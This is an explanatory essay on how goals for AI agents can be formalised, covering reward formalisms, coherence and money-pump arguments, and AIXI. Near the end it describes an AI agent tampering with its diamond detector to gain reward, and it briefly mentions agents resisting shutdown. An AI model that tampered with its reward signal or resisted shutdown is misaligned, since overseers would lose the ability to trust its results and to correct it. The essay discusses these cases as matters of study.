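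The theorem also applies to learners that know nothing about their environment in advance, so positive results remain possible under added assumptions. Suppose the robot knows that any latch that can fail does so on at least 1% of nights. A faulty latch then has at most a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000 nights, so the robot can safely trust one that has. But the designer has to supply this knowledge, and the guarantee no longer holds if she is wrong.

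### Two objectives at once

When the cleaning robot divides its time between Ana's room and Ben's, an equally weighted sum ranks that policy level with the two extremes. Other balanced options can rank lower. Suppose an architect has drawn three designs for the flat. The first is worth 10 to Ana and 0 to Ben, the second is worth 4 to each, and the third is worth 0 to Ana and 10 to Ben. With any positive weights, the balanced design's weighted sum is 80% of the average of the other two, so no such sum selects it. If we instead score each design by its value to the worse-off flatmate, the scores are 0, 4 and 0, and the balanced design wins. Multiplying the two values also selects it, giving 0, 16 and 0.

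When outcomes involve chance, it matters whether we apply such a rule before or after averaging. Suppose Ana and Ben flip a coin to choose between the two extreme designs, which gives each of them an expected value of 5. If we average first and then look at the worse-off flatmate, the coin flip scores 5 and beats the balanced design. If we look at the worse-off flatmate in each outcome and then average, the coin flip scores 0, because one of them always ends up with nothing, so we still choose the balanced design. Subramani and colleagues call the first kind of objective "outer" and the second "inner". The inner objective seems better for a flat that two people will live in for years, though the outer one may be fine for deciding who washes up tonight.

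The inner version assigns a utility to each outcome, so expected utility theory can express it. The outer version violates independence, since it ranks both extreme designs below the balanced one but a mixture of them above it. No utility function over outcomes can express the outer version, yet it can be easier to optimize than the inner one. Each flatmate's value is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state, so linear programming can maximize the lower of the two values in a small, known environment. To optimize the inner version, the agent generally has to remember how much each flatmate has received so far. So some objectives that require a more expressive formalism can still be quite manageable to optimize, and Subramani and colleagues cite multi-objective methods that researchers have applied to water systems and radiotherapy.

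### How the seventeen compare

Subramani and colleagues count one formalism as at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ordering of policies that the other can. They determine whether this holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs of formalisms and show the results in a diagram, with more expressive formalisms higher up.

- Markov rewards are near the bottom, with reward machines directly above them. LTL and limit average reward, which scores a policy by its long-run average reward per step, are neither above nor below these two.
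- Utility functions over trajectories are above all four. The inner objectives are exactly as expressive as these.
- Regularised reinforcement learning and outer nonlinear Markov rewards are above Markov rewards, but neither above nor below trajectory utilities. The first adds a term that depends on the policy's action probabilities, as some methods for training language models do. The second applies a function to the expected return.
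- Functions that assign any number to a policy's whole lottery over trajectories are above everything so far. Outer multi-objective rewards are equally expressive.
- Next come arbitrary orderings of these lotteries, and functions that assign any number to each policy. Neither can express everything the other can.
- At the very top, the designer simply supplies the complete ordering of policies.

Five of the more practical formalisms can each express something that the others cannot: regularised reinforcement learning, outer nonlinear Markov rewards, reward machines, LTL and limit average reward. For example, a slight change in a policy only slightly changes its value under a reward machine, but under LTL a one-in-a-million chance of leaving the door open each night can lower the value from 1 to 0. Limit average reward doesn't depend on anything that happens only at the start, so a robot that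 floods the bathroom on its first day and behaves perfectly from then on gets a perfect score. An outer nonlinear reward can express the goal of bringing the post with a probability of at least 50%, with no preference for higher probabilities. A trajectory utility cannot, because if trajectories with the post have higher utility, making them more probable always raises the expected utility.

Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the most expressive formalisms is tractable to optimize in general, but they do not prove this, and they leave the trade-off between expressiveness and tractability to future work. Their suspicion is plausible, if only because arbitrary orderings of policies have no structure that an algorithm could exploit. A designer who could write out the complete ordering would not need optimization, since she could take the first policy on her list.

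Some positions in the diagram depend on mathematical tricks. Subramani and colleagues show that an inner objective with a single reward function can match any trajectory utility by encoding an entire infinite trajectory in one real number, which takes more precision than any computer has. The outer multi-objective formalism reaches its position only with a separate reward function for every combination of state, action and next state, which means 300 reward functions for ten states and three actions.

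The comparison also covers only policies that depend solely on the current state. This is a significant restriction for ordinary tasks, because a robot on the errand needs to remember whether it has already fetched the post. When policies can have memory, reward machines, which were near the bottom of the diagram, can express orderings that one of the formalisms near the top cannot.

Richer formalisms also make it harder to learn goals from people. Engineers often train a reward model on human judgments. Researchers used this method to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which would have been hard to describe in code. Subramani and colleagues note that many of these models assign a number to each step, an approach that assumes a Markov reward can express the task. Researchers have made only preliminary attempts to learn reward machines, LTL formulas or limit average rewards.

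There is also a case for using nothing more expressive than trajectory utilities. If only finitely many trajectories are possible, any complete and transitive ordering of lotteries that a trajectory utility cannot express must violate continuity or independence. Subramani and colleagues concede that someone who accepts both axioms may see little to gain from more expressive formalisms. But the courier's limit on average complaints and the coin flip over the washing-up both violate independence, and neither seems foolish. Two more recent papers examine how much of planning still works when we relax the axioms.

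### Strict priorities

An owner violates the continuity axiom if she thinks no convenience could justify any additional risk of a flooded flat.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on a theorem that Melvin Hausner published in 1954. If preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence but not necessarily continuity, we can still represent them by expected utility, but each outcome gets a list of utilities instead of a single one. Such preferences are called lexicographic because the agent compares two lists as we order words in a dictionary, where the first entry that differs decides.

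When there is a single unacceptable outcome, two entries are enough. The agent first compares the probability of avoiding that outcome, and breaks ties by the expected utility of everything else. Suppose a robot can fill the tub in 5 minutes with a 0.101% risk of a flood, or in 60 minutes with a 0.100% risk. A lexicographic robot chooses the 60-minute option. A robot that counts a flood as 100,000 lost minutes chooses the 5-minute option, because its expected total is 5 + 101 = 106 minutes, against 60 + 100 = 160. A robot that minimizes time subject to a flood risk of at most 0.2% also chooses the 5-minute option.

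To extend the theorem to sequences of events, Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom of memorylessness. It requires each event either to leave the agent's ranking of possible futures unchanged or to make it indifferent between all of them. The utility of an event e followed by a sequence τ then has a familiar form:

u(e·τ) = r(e) + Γ(e)·u(τ)

This is the discounted return again, but r and u are now lists, and a matrix Γ replaces the discount factor. Higher priorities can affect lower ones through this matrix, but not the other way round.

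Much of the theory of planning still holds for lexicographic preferences. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that every finite lexicographic decision process with suitable discounting has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, involves no randomness and is best from every starting state, as ordinary Markov decision processes do. But in problems with a limit on an average, like the courier's, the best policy may have to randomize and may depend on where the agent starts. Shakerinava and colleagues attribute this difference to the fact that such limits violate both the independence and continuity axioms, while lexicographic preferences violate only continuity.

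However, the theorem doesn't directly cover the flood example that motivated it. The proof requires a discount at every level of priority, but the two-entry utility for an unacceptable outcome does not discount the chance of disaster. The theorem also establishes that a good policy exists without providing an efficient way to find one. Earlier researchers have developed algorithms for lexicographic optimization, but Shakerinava and colleagues propose no new ones and say that it "remains challenging".

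A strict priority can also ruin an ordinary task. A robot that puts flood risk strictly first would leave the tub empty, because the surest way to avoid a flood is never to turn on the tap. The second entry would matter only when two actions were equally safe, and a robot that estimates risks from experience will rarely find an exact tie. One earlier algorithm allows each objective some slack, which lets the robot run the bath but gives up the strict priority. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that goals that truly permit no trade-offs may be uncommon in practice.

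### Preferences that depend on the past

Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, studies someone who decides how much to consume in each of a fixed number of periods, and whose tastes and attitude to risk may depend on everything that has happened so far. Haskell therefore drops memorylessness, and does not assume independence either. The axioms include completeness, transitivity, continuity and dynamic consistency, meaning that if one plan is at least as good as another in every situation that might arise tomorrow, it is at least as good today.

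Under these and a few more technical conditions, the value of a plan after history h is

U(h, plan) = W(h, c, M(h, U_next))

Here c is today's consumption, and U_next lists the value of the rest of the plan for each situation that might arise tomorrow. The function M reduces this list to a single number, and W combines that number with c. In expected utility theory M would be an average, but here it can be more pessimistic, such as the lowest average over a range of probabilities the person considers possible.

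Because both functions can depend on the whole history, this formula alone does not make planning easier. Planning gets easier when a small summary of the history is enough. Suppose a diner enjoys a meal only to the extent that it exceeds what he is used to, and his habit moves halfway towards each new meal. Then one number, his current habit, captures everything that matters about his past meals. If his habit is 6 and he has a meal worth 10, the meal exceeds his habit by 4 and his habit rises to 8, so the same meal tomorrow would exceed it by only 2.

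Haskell shows how to find such a summary in general. We treat two histories as the same if they end in the same physical state, if the person values each future plan the same after either one, and if they remain equivalent after any further step they share. This gives the smallest memory that supports a step-by-step calculation. For the robot receptionist, that memory would hold only the language of the greeting until the robot has given directions. The designer's preferences determine what the robot should remember, but she has to know how she would rank plans after every possible history.

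Dynamic programming then works on the merged histories. If J(x) is the best achievable value in merged state x, then

J(x) = the largest value, over all c, of W(x, c, M(x, J_next))

where J_next lists the best achievable values in the merged states that might come next. Haskell proves that a policy which follows this equation is optimal among all policies, including those that use the full history. The proof requires the available choices to depend only on the merged state, and to vary continuously with it. Whether planning is efficient depends on how many histories merge. For the diner, a single extra number is enough. For someone to whom every detail of the past matters, no histories merge and the calculation is as large as before.

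The model fits saving and spending better than housework. Its physical state changes independently of what the person consumes, whereas a robot that turns on a tap changes the physical state directly.

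## What preference coherence requires and what it leaves open

Several of the goals in the last two sections violate one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. The courier's limit on average complaints violates independence, and the owner's strict priority on flood risk violates continuity. According to a well-known argument in AI safety, capable AI systems will not have preferences like these. If the argument is right, a designer can't rely on such a goal, because a capable enough system will behave like an expected utility maximizer anyway.

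Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, traces the argument to Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky and breaks it into three premises.

- Exploitability: if an agent violates any of the four axioms, someone can offer it a series of trades that leaves it with a guaranteed loss.
- Avoidance: AI systems that are roughly as capable as humans will not be exploitable in this way.
- Informativeness: knowing that a system behaves as if it maximized expected utility helps us predict what it will do.

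The exploitability and avoidance premises together imply that capable systems satisfy the axioms and so, by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, behave as if they maximized expected utility. Without the informativeness premise, this conclusion would be true but useless. Bales rejects all three premises, though he thinks weaker versions may hold.

### Paying to go round in a circle

Cyclic preferences are the easiest to exploit. In Bales's example, an agent prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot. It starts with an apple. A trader offers to swap the apple for a banana, then the banana for a carrot, and then the carrot for an apple, charging a penny each time. The agent wants each swap, so it ends up with an apple again and three pence less, and a hundred rounds cost it £3.

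An agent that looks ahead can escape this simple version. Suppose it knows that the trader will make these three offers and that refusing one ends the trading. It can work out that once it has the carrot, it will pay to get the apple back. Accepting the carrot would therefore leave it with the apple, and it prefers the banana. So it buys the banana for a penny, a trade it likes, and refuses the carrot. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson builds more elaborate pumps that should work even against an agent that knows every offer in advance.

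An agent's preferences can also violate transitivity without forming a cycle. Suppose a coffee drinker can't taste a single grain of sugar. She finds no sugar and one grain equally good, one grain and two equally good, and so on, but she prefers black coffee to coffee with 300 grains. If she starts with black coffee and accepts 300 swaps, each adding one grain, she ends up with coffee she likes less. But she is indifferent to every swap, so nothing forces her to accept, and it is harder to build a pump that compels her to lose.

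Violating independence can also cost an agent money. Many people in Allais's example prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. Suppose one of them holds a ticket for the 34% chance and pays a cent to exchange it for the 33% chance. The organizer then announces whether the draw has fallen on one of the 66 tickets, out of 100, that pay nothing either way. If it has, she has lost a cent. If it hasn't, she has 33 chances in 34 of winning $2,500. If she would rather have $2,400 for certain, she pays another cent to swap back, which leaves her with her original ticket and two cents less.

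Bales reports that nobody has found a money pump that guarantees a loss for agents that violate continuity. The closest case is an agent like the flood-averse robot, which will pay a penny to remove a flood risk of 10%, 0.1%, or one in a billion. The robot gets something it values for its penny, though the trade may look foolish. Bales calls this quasi-exploitation and doubts that capable systems would have to avoid it. So the exploitability premise fails for this axiom, and an agent with strict priorities can escape the argument. Bales suggests that we could do without continuity, as Hausner's theorem does, or keep it as a simplifying assumption when we model an agent.

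### Options that an agent cannot rank

Completeness is the most important axiom for the argument, since Gustafsson's defences of the other three all assume it. At first sight it seems to need no defence, because an agent offered X or Y has to do something, and if it shows no consistent preference, we could call it indifferent.

In *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley explains that someone can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. Suppose a woman can have either a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album, and she prefers neither to the other. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it, just as adding a dollar to one of two pots of ten dollars would make her prefer that pot. But she may well still have no preference after the dollar is added. In that case she has a preferential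 gap between the egg and the album, and her preferences are incomplete.

Not everyone considers incomplete preferences a defect. Mandler, in *Economics without Preferences*, argues that people can rationally be of several minds about goods that do not provide different amounts of one common benefit. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, also denies that rationality requires completeness. He proposes replacing transitivity with a weaker requirement, Suzumura consistency, which rules out any cycle in which the agent likes each option at least as much as the one before it and strictly prefers at least one option to the one before it.

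But someone could exploit this gap in the woman's preferences. Let A be the egg with a dollar, A− the egg alone, and B the album. She prefers A to A− and ranks neither against B. Suppose she starts with A and someone offers her B in exchange. She doesn't prefer A to B, so she may accept. If he then offers her A− for B, she may accept again, because she doesn't prefer B to A−. She would then have the egg without the dollar, although she could have kept both.

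Unlike the agent with the fruit, she never had to make these trades. Thornley points out that she can avoid the loss by never choosing anything worse than an option she turned down earlier. After giving up A for B, she refuses A− because it is worse than A. This doesn't go against her preferences, since she doesn't prefer A− to B.

Thornley argues that the rule protects an agent against every money pump for completeness and never forces it to choose an option it likes less than another available one. His proof assumes that the agent knows which choices lie ahead, can reason backwards from them, and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose the agent can turn down A to get a choice between B and C. It will do so only if at least one of them is no worse than A. The rule could then force it to act against its preferences only by excluding B as worse than A and leaving C, which it likes less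 than B. But by transitivity C would also be worse than A, so the agent would not have turned down A.

In his essay, Thornley went through the theorems usually cited for the common claim that an agent must either maximize expected utility or risk a needless loss, and found that none of them proves it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about losses. Dutch book arguments, which show that someone with inconsistent probabilities can be led into bets that lose money whatever happens, concern beliefs rather than preferences. The complete class theorem does concern policies that do worse than an alternative in some circumstances and better in none, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

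Some critics of the essay thought the dispute was largely about wording, since people leave out some of a theorem's assumptions when they summarize it in plain English. One critic gave a short theorem showing that an agent has no cyclic preferences if it assigns a price to every swap and cannot be money-pumped. Thornley agreed that it was a theorem. But an agent with a price for every swap already has complete preferences, so the theorem doesn't help justify completeness, the disputed axiom. Another critic found completeness quite reasonable and asked for an example of a capable, useful system without it. One reply was that completing one's preferences takes effort. An agent might have to think a hundred times as long to fill every gap in its preferences, and filling them arbitrarily could create cycles, which are easier to exploit than gaps.

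### Whether the past should matter

Gustafsson's defence of completeness rests on what he calls decision-tree separability, the principle that whether an option is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. When the woman chooses between the album and the egg, she can no longer get the egg with the dollar. The egg alone is not worse than the album, so she seems to have no reason to refuse it.

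Gustafsson concludes that if she may take the egg at that point, but making both trades is irrational, the mistake must lie in the earlier trade. Rationality would therefore require her to keep A whenever the alternative is a later choice between A− and B. He uses this requirement to build a money pump that forces an agent with incomplete preferences into a loss.

Thornley replies that the argument in AI safety is a prediction about what advanced systems will do, whereas Gustafsson is concerned with what rationality demands. The prediction requires assuming that an advanced system's choices never depend on options it has already passed up. But a machine can easily store a list of those options, and an agent with gaps in its preferences has an obvious use for one. A designer could build an agent that consults the list even if the agent has no reason to do so at the moment of choice.

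This seems right, but it leaves open whether anyone will build such an agent or whether training will produce one. Bales himself suspects that the money pump for completeness does work when the aim is to model how AI systems behave, though he doesn't argue for this in detail.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) turns a rule like Thornley's into a formal theory of choice. At each point, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable given its preferences, rules out any that another of these plans beat at an earlier point, and picks any of the rest. Petersen proves that if an agent's preferences satisfy Suzumura consistency and it reasons backwards, an agent using this rule never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain. This holds even when the agent is uncertain about what will happen.

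Such an agent might gradually come to behave as if its preferences were complete. After giving up A for B, the woman acts as if she preferred B to A−, and after enough choices she might have no gaps left. Petersen answers this worry with the example of a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water, which are equally far away in different directions. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict which one it will reach, but it could equally well have gone the other way, and walking hasn't given it a preference. It is less clear what happens if the agent meets options it had never thought of. Petersen proves that even then, in the cases he covers, some gaps always remain.

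Incomplete preferences also make it harder to choose under uncertainty. Suppose a coin flip decides which of two boxes contains the egg and which contains the album, and someone then adds a dollar to the left box. The left box offers the same chances as the right one, plus a dollar, so it seems the woman should take it. But however the coin landed, she is choosing between an egg and an album, and a dollar doesn't settle that choice for her, so it also seems that she may take either box. Francis and Gustafsson, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that she should take the left one. An agent with complete preferences never faces this conflict, so a theory that gives up completeness needs a fuller rule of choice.

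### Why a committee might sign a contract

John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* argues that a system can be impossible to exploit without having a utility function, and gives financial markets as an example. It models such a system as a committee of subagents, each with a utility function and a veto. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) withdraws part of this argument. It credits Nate Soares with the objection that the subagents would do better by making a deal that completes the committee's preferences.

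Their example is a pizza that the two of them have to share. These are their utilities for three toppings:

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John and David share a pizza. From time to time, someone offers to replace it with another, and they accept only if both prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John refuses to trade mushroom for anchovy, and David refuses to trade anchovy for pepperoni. As a pair, they can't rank anchovy against either of the other two.

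Before the offers begin, they could agree that John will sometimes allow the swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David will sometimes allow the one from anchovy to pepperoni. They choose the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. Suppose, over many evenings, ten pizzas that would have been mushroom are now anchovy, and ten that would have been anchovy are now pepperoni. John loses 10 points on the first group and gains 20 on the second, while David gains 20 and loses 10. Each is 10 points better off, because overall ten mushroom pizzas have become pepperoni.

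Wentworth and Lorell conclude that incomplete preferences like these are unstable. As long as the system prefers one option to another and can't rank a third against either, it can gain from a contract that fills in some of the missing preferences. They expect the system to keep filling in preferences until it maximizes a utility function.

The essay also lists several weaknesses in the argument. The subagents plan ahead when they sign the contract but ignore the future when they vote on a trade. They must also agree about which offers are likely to come. A reader of the essay added that contracts may be hard to draw up, and that two rational agents who each have private information can fail to reach a deal that would benefit both.

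A more basic objection is that the committee's losses come from its voting procedure. The committee accepts a trade only if every member prefers the new pizza to the current one, so it refuses anchovy even when anchovy would lead to something better. Petersen shows that a single agent with incomplete preferences can follow a different rule under which it never misses a sure gain, so a contract can offer it no further sure gain. The argument therefore applies better to actual committees than to all agents with incomplete preferences. Still, a designer might find it simpler to build an agent with complete preferences than one that needs a special rule to manage incomplete ones. This matters in practice because Thornley hopes to use incomplete preferences to build agents that don't resist being shut down.

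### Whether immunity is worth its cost

Even where a pump exists, a capable system might not bother to protect itself. The case for the avoidance premise is that developers, competition and AI systems themselves will all put a great deal of work into making AI more competent, and that this work will remove exploitable preferences. Bales replies that company boards are under strong competitive pressure too, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles. Suppose three directors rank three plans as follows:

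- Alice: Z, then X, then Y.
- Bob: X, then Y, then Z.
- Carol: Y, then Z, then X.

Two of a board's three members prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. If the board decides by majority vote, it could in principle pay for a series of swaps that returns it to the option it started with. Boards still use majority voting, presumably because nobody exploits this or because voting has other advantages.

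Bales thinks the benefits of immunity to money pumps are easy to overestimate. To run one, someone has to know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them, and have the right goods to trade. People usually take advantage of one another through fraud, threats or better information, and an agent that satisfied all four axioms would still be vulnerable to these.

Making a system's preferences consistent also takes work that could go toward other improvements, such as teaching it how the stock market works. Calculating expected utilities exactly takes too much computation if the system describes the world in fine detail. It can use a coarser description or an approximation, but may then miss things that matter.

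Cyclic preferences can harm an agent even if there is nobody to exploit them, because they can waste its time. An agent comparing three options could switch from the first to the second, then to the third, then back to the first, and never decide. But it could also stop after a minute and take whichever option it had in mind, which is far easier than working out a utility function.

Bales ends up with a weaker version of the premise. He expects competitive pressure to make AI systems harder to exploit, especially in situations they meet often and where exploitation is a real danger. This seems plausible, but it would still allow a household robot to have many inconsistent preferences about things nobody offers to trade.

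### A utility function for every policy

If a system maximizes expected utility but its utility function can be anything, we can't predict anything about it.

Take any policy π that gives a definite action in every situation. For each history h, let

u(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one that π gives, and 0 otherwise.

For any policy π that never picks actions at random, we can define a utility function that gives 1 to every history π might produce and 0 to all others. An agent that follows π is certain to score 1, the highest possible score, so π maximizes the expected value of that function. This is true even of the policy of a robot that floods the bathroom every Tuesday. The same construction works for a policy that picks some of its actions at random, though other policies may tie with it.

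Bales points out that even the agent that pays three pence to get its apple back can be seen as coherent if we describe its outcomes by time. It may prefer a banana to an apple at time 1, a carrot to a banana at time 2, and an apple to a carrot at time 3. On this description its preferences contain no cycle, and the trades were worth the three pence to it.

This result is consistent with the earlier one that no utility function over histories can express the courier's goal, because that goal was a ranking of lotteries, while here the utility function only has to put one policy at the top. The result is a problem for anyone who wants to predict how an unfamiliar system will behave knowing only that it maximizes something. It isn't a problem for a designer who wrote the utility function herself, since she knows what it rewards.

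Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this point against the argument that preference coherence makes advanced AI dangerous. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace 2021) restates his reasoning with the example of a creature that lies on the ground twitching. The creature is an expected utility maximizer, because it maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to exactly those twitches. But it isn't pursuing a goal in the ordinary sense, and it is unlikely to gather resources or threaten anyone. So if AI systems are dangerous because they pursue goals, coherence alone doesn't show that they will pursue them.

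### Grace's reply

Grace accepts that any behaviour could in principle maximize some utility function. But she thinks Shah's argument shows only that preference coherence does not rule out any behaviour. Coherence may still make some behaviour much more likely.

Grace's main point is that an agent has internal states as well as behaviour. An observer can invent a utility function that fits a creature's twitching, but if the creature wants something else and its desires conflict, it has a reason to change. Grace compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy there. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The two cars look the same from outside, but we expect the second couple to settle their argument eventually and drive off.

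Grace also imagines an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, and later accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't go to the morning classes that were the point of the upgrade. Perhaps this exact sequence of purchases was the program's goal. But if its only aims are for the user to have a good membership and more money, and it weighs these differently in different comparisons, it is wasting money by its own standards. The program or its makers might correct this, or a less wasteful rival might replace it.

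Grace expects such corrections to leave an agent's aims roughly as they were. If an agent sometimes trades a red ball for ten blue ones and sometimes demands fifteen, it will probably settle on a rate in between, such as twelve. It is unlikely to come to care about one particular sequence of trades. Once it stops working against itself, it will pursue its aims more effectively. So she thinks that pressure towards preference coherence is also pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, and at least weakly towards danger.

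Grace acknowledges that the pressure could be weak, since hundreds of thousands of years have not been enough to make humans consistent in cases like Allais's. She also acknowledges that it may not apply to a system that has no preferences beyond a tendency to behave in certain ways. Her reply is convincing for an agent that already wants ordinary things like money and can tell when it is wasting them. But that is a substantial assumption about the agent's internals, and it doesn't follow from the axioms.

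### Counting only simple utility functions

We can also get predictions from expected utility theory by restricting which utility functions we allow. Bales suggests that we might expect advanced systems to have fairly simple ones, perhaps because these are easier to compute. In a stronger version of this idea, a utility function counts as explaining a policy only if it is simpler than the policy.

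The function that rewards twitching fails this test, because we have to write out the entire policy to say which histories get a 1. A chess program passes easily, because "win the game" is far shorter than a list of the program's moves in every position. A thermostat is a borderline case. Its policy, "turn on the heating below 19 degrees", is about as short as any goal we could give it, so talking about goals gains us little.

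The test also helps in new situations. When a strong chess player faces a position nobody has seen before, we can predict her next move better from her goal of winning than from a list of her past moves. But someone who never lies follows a simple policy, and a utility function over outcomes that produces the same behaviour may be very complicated.

The test is hard to state precisely. A chess program might consist of a short search procedure and a statement of the goal. That program is a description of the policy, so the goal and the procedure together can't be shorter than the policy's shortest description. So we have to compare the goal with a description that doesn't work by searching for good outcomes, such as a list of rules. Even then, the result depends on the language we write the descriptions in. We also have to restrict the agent's beliefs, as Bales notes, since strange enough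 beliefs can make almost any behaviour fit a simple goal.

A bigger gap in the argument is that an agent with a very complicated utility function is just as safe from money pumps as one with a simple function. To show that capable systems will have simple goals, we would need evidence about how they are trained and what they learn.

### Whether changeable minds would fix their values

Some people in online AI safety debates deny that capable minds tend towards fixed goals. An agent has what they call "strong coherence" if it behaves roughly as if it maximized a single unchanging utility function over states of the world. This is much more demanding than preference coherence, which allows utility functions over whole histories.

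The argument draws on shard theory, which holds that learning leaves a mind with many separate tendencies, or shards, each of which becomes stronger in situations like those where it brought rewards in the past. A man might be competitive at work and generous at home without having any fixed rate at which he would trade winning for giving. The argument holds that we can build sophisticated minds only through training or some similar search, and that this gives them changeable values that depend on context. It concludes that such a mind would not choose to become a maximizer of one unchanging function, because it would lose most of what it cares about.

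Most people would probably refuse, and Bales gives a related reason why a machine might. Suppose an AI system prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and is designing its successor. To make the successor's preferences transitive, it has to leave out one of its own. If the successor prefers A to C, it will pay to get A instead of C. The original system prefers C to A, so by its preferences the successor would be paying for a worse outcome.

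Defenders of fixed goals reply that a mind need not change all at once. If some of its tendencies work together and others interfere with one another, those that cooperate will achieve more and may gradually take over. People can already suppress an immediate desire for a long-term plan, and many would take a pill to get rid of a craving that conflicted with things they cared about more. Each such change removes a conflict. A mind that can predict a shift in its values may also want to prevent it, since its future self would otherwise undo its present work.

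The sceptics answer that even tendencies that cooperate have no fixed weights. The man who is competitive at work and generous at home doesn't have to see this as a conflict. A utility function over histories could describe him by scoring the same act differently in different places, so he could satisfy all the axioms without becoming more single-minded. But if his two tendencies did clash, for instance over whether to work late on his daughter's birthday, he might decide that one should always give way to the other. Someone who refused the pill could still make many small decisions like this one, and neither side has shown where they would lead.

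## AIXI, the most complete formal agent, and where it fails

Consistency axioms leave an agent's beliefs and goals almost entirely open. AIXI, a mathematical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, specifies nearly everything they leave open. It starts with a probability for every environment that a computer program could simulate, aims to collect as much reward as possible, and plans without error. No computer can run AIXI, but its supporters treat it as a gold standard for agents that computers can run.

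### How AIXI chooses an action

At each step, AIXI sends an action to its environment, which returns an observation and a reward. AIXI treats the environment as an unknown program on a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. Before observing anything, AIXI gives each ℓ-bit program a weight of 2^(−ℓ), the chance of producing that program by flipping a fair coin for each bit. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simpler environments get more weight.

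Demski and Garrabrant give the formula for the action at step k, when the last step is m:

aₖ = argmax[aₖ] Σ[oₖrₖ] … max[aₘ] Σ[oₘrₘ] (rₖ + … + rₘ) · Σ[q] 2^(−ℓ(q))

The last sum includes only programs q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ. The symbols mean the following:

- aᵢ, oᵢ and rᵢ are the action, observation and reward at step i;
- U is the universal machine, q is a program and ℓ(q) is its length in bits;
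- U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ means that program q, given these actions, outputs these observations and rewards;
- Σ[oₖrₖ] adds up the results for every observation and reward that might follow action aₖ;
- max[aₘ] takes the score of the best action at step m, and argmax[aₖ] takes the best action itself.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum is the total weight of the programs that would produce a particular history. This sum also accounts for learning, because any program inconsistent with what AIXI has already observed drops out. The bracket adds up the rewards from the present step onward. The rest of the formula works backwards from the last step to the present one. Sums and maxima alternate because AIXI will observe the result of each action before it chooses the next.

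Suppose AIXI has two pulls, each on either of two levers, and only two programs are possible. The first program is 3 bits long and has weight 1/8. In it, the left lever gives a reward of 4 and the right lever gives nothing. The second is 5 bits long and has weight 1/32. In it, the left lever gives a reward of 4 and the right lever gives 10.

- If it starts with the right lever, it finds out which program is running. If the lever pays nothing, the best second pull is left, for a total of 4. If the lever pays 10, the best second pull is right, for a total of 20. The score is 1/8·4 + 1/32·20 = 1.125.
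- If it starts with the left lever, it gets 4 and learns nothing. The best second pull is left again, for a total of 8 under either program. The score is 1/8·8 + 1/32·8 = 1.25.

AIXI therefore pulls left. With three pulls, however, starting with the right lever scores 1/8·8 + 1/32·30 = 1.94 and pulling only the left lever scores 1.88, so AIXI tries the right lever first. It needs no separate rule for exploring because the formula already includes the value of the information gained.

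AIXI considers infinitely many programs. Some run forever without producing more output, and no general method can identify them. Leike (2016) proved in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that even a program that may revise its answer any finite number of times before settling on it cannot compute AIXI. Such a program can, however, find actions whose expected reward is within any chosen margin of AIXI's.

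### An agent that is supposed to make diamonds

AIXI's rewards may depend on the whole history, so the limits of Markov rewards don't apply to it. But its goal is still to maximize a number that it receives. AI safety researchers often illustrate the difficulty with an agent meant to make as many diamonds as possible. This is about as simple as a goal in the physical world can be, since a diamond is just carbon atoms each bonded to four others.

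The obvious approach is to connect AIXI to a detector that gives it one point per diamond. Because AIXI maximizes points, it will tamper with the detector if that yields more points than making diamonds. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) objects to rewards for this reason. A reward is only a proxy for the changes in the world that the builders care about, and he would rather put those changes directly into the utility function.

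But AIXI gives us nowhere to put them, because its hypotheses are arbitrary programs with no shared vocabulary. One program might simulate atoms, another quantum fields, and a third might generate the same camera images from rules about shapes and colours. To count diamonds, the designer would need a way to find them in the working memory of every program. AIXI can make predictions without this because it uses only the programs' outputs.

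De Blanc studies a smaller version of the problem. An agent starts with a model of the world that its programmers understand, and its utility function refers to things in that model. The agent then learns a better model. For example, an agent that knows classical physics might have the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If its new quantum model doesn't contain atoms, the goal no longer has a clear meaning. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

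His solution is to translate the new model into the old one. An algorithm matches each new state with one or more old states, gives each match a probability, and sets the new state's utility to the average utility of its matches, weighted by probability. It also translates old states into new ones, and chooses both translations to minimize the error from using one model in place of the other. Translating a new state into the old model, working out an action's effect there, and translating the result back should give roughly what the new model predicts. The two models should also make the same predictions about what the agent will see.

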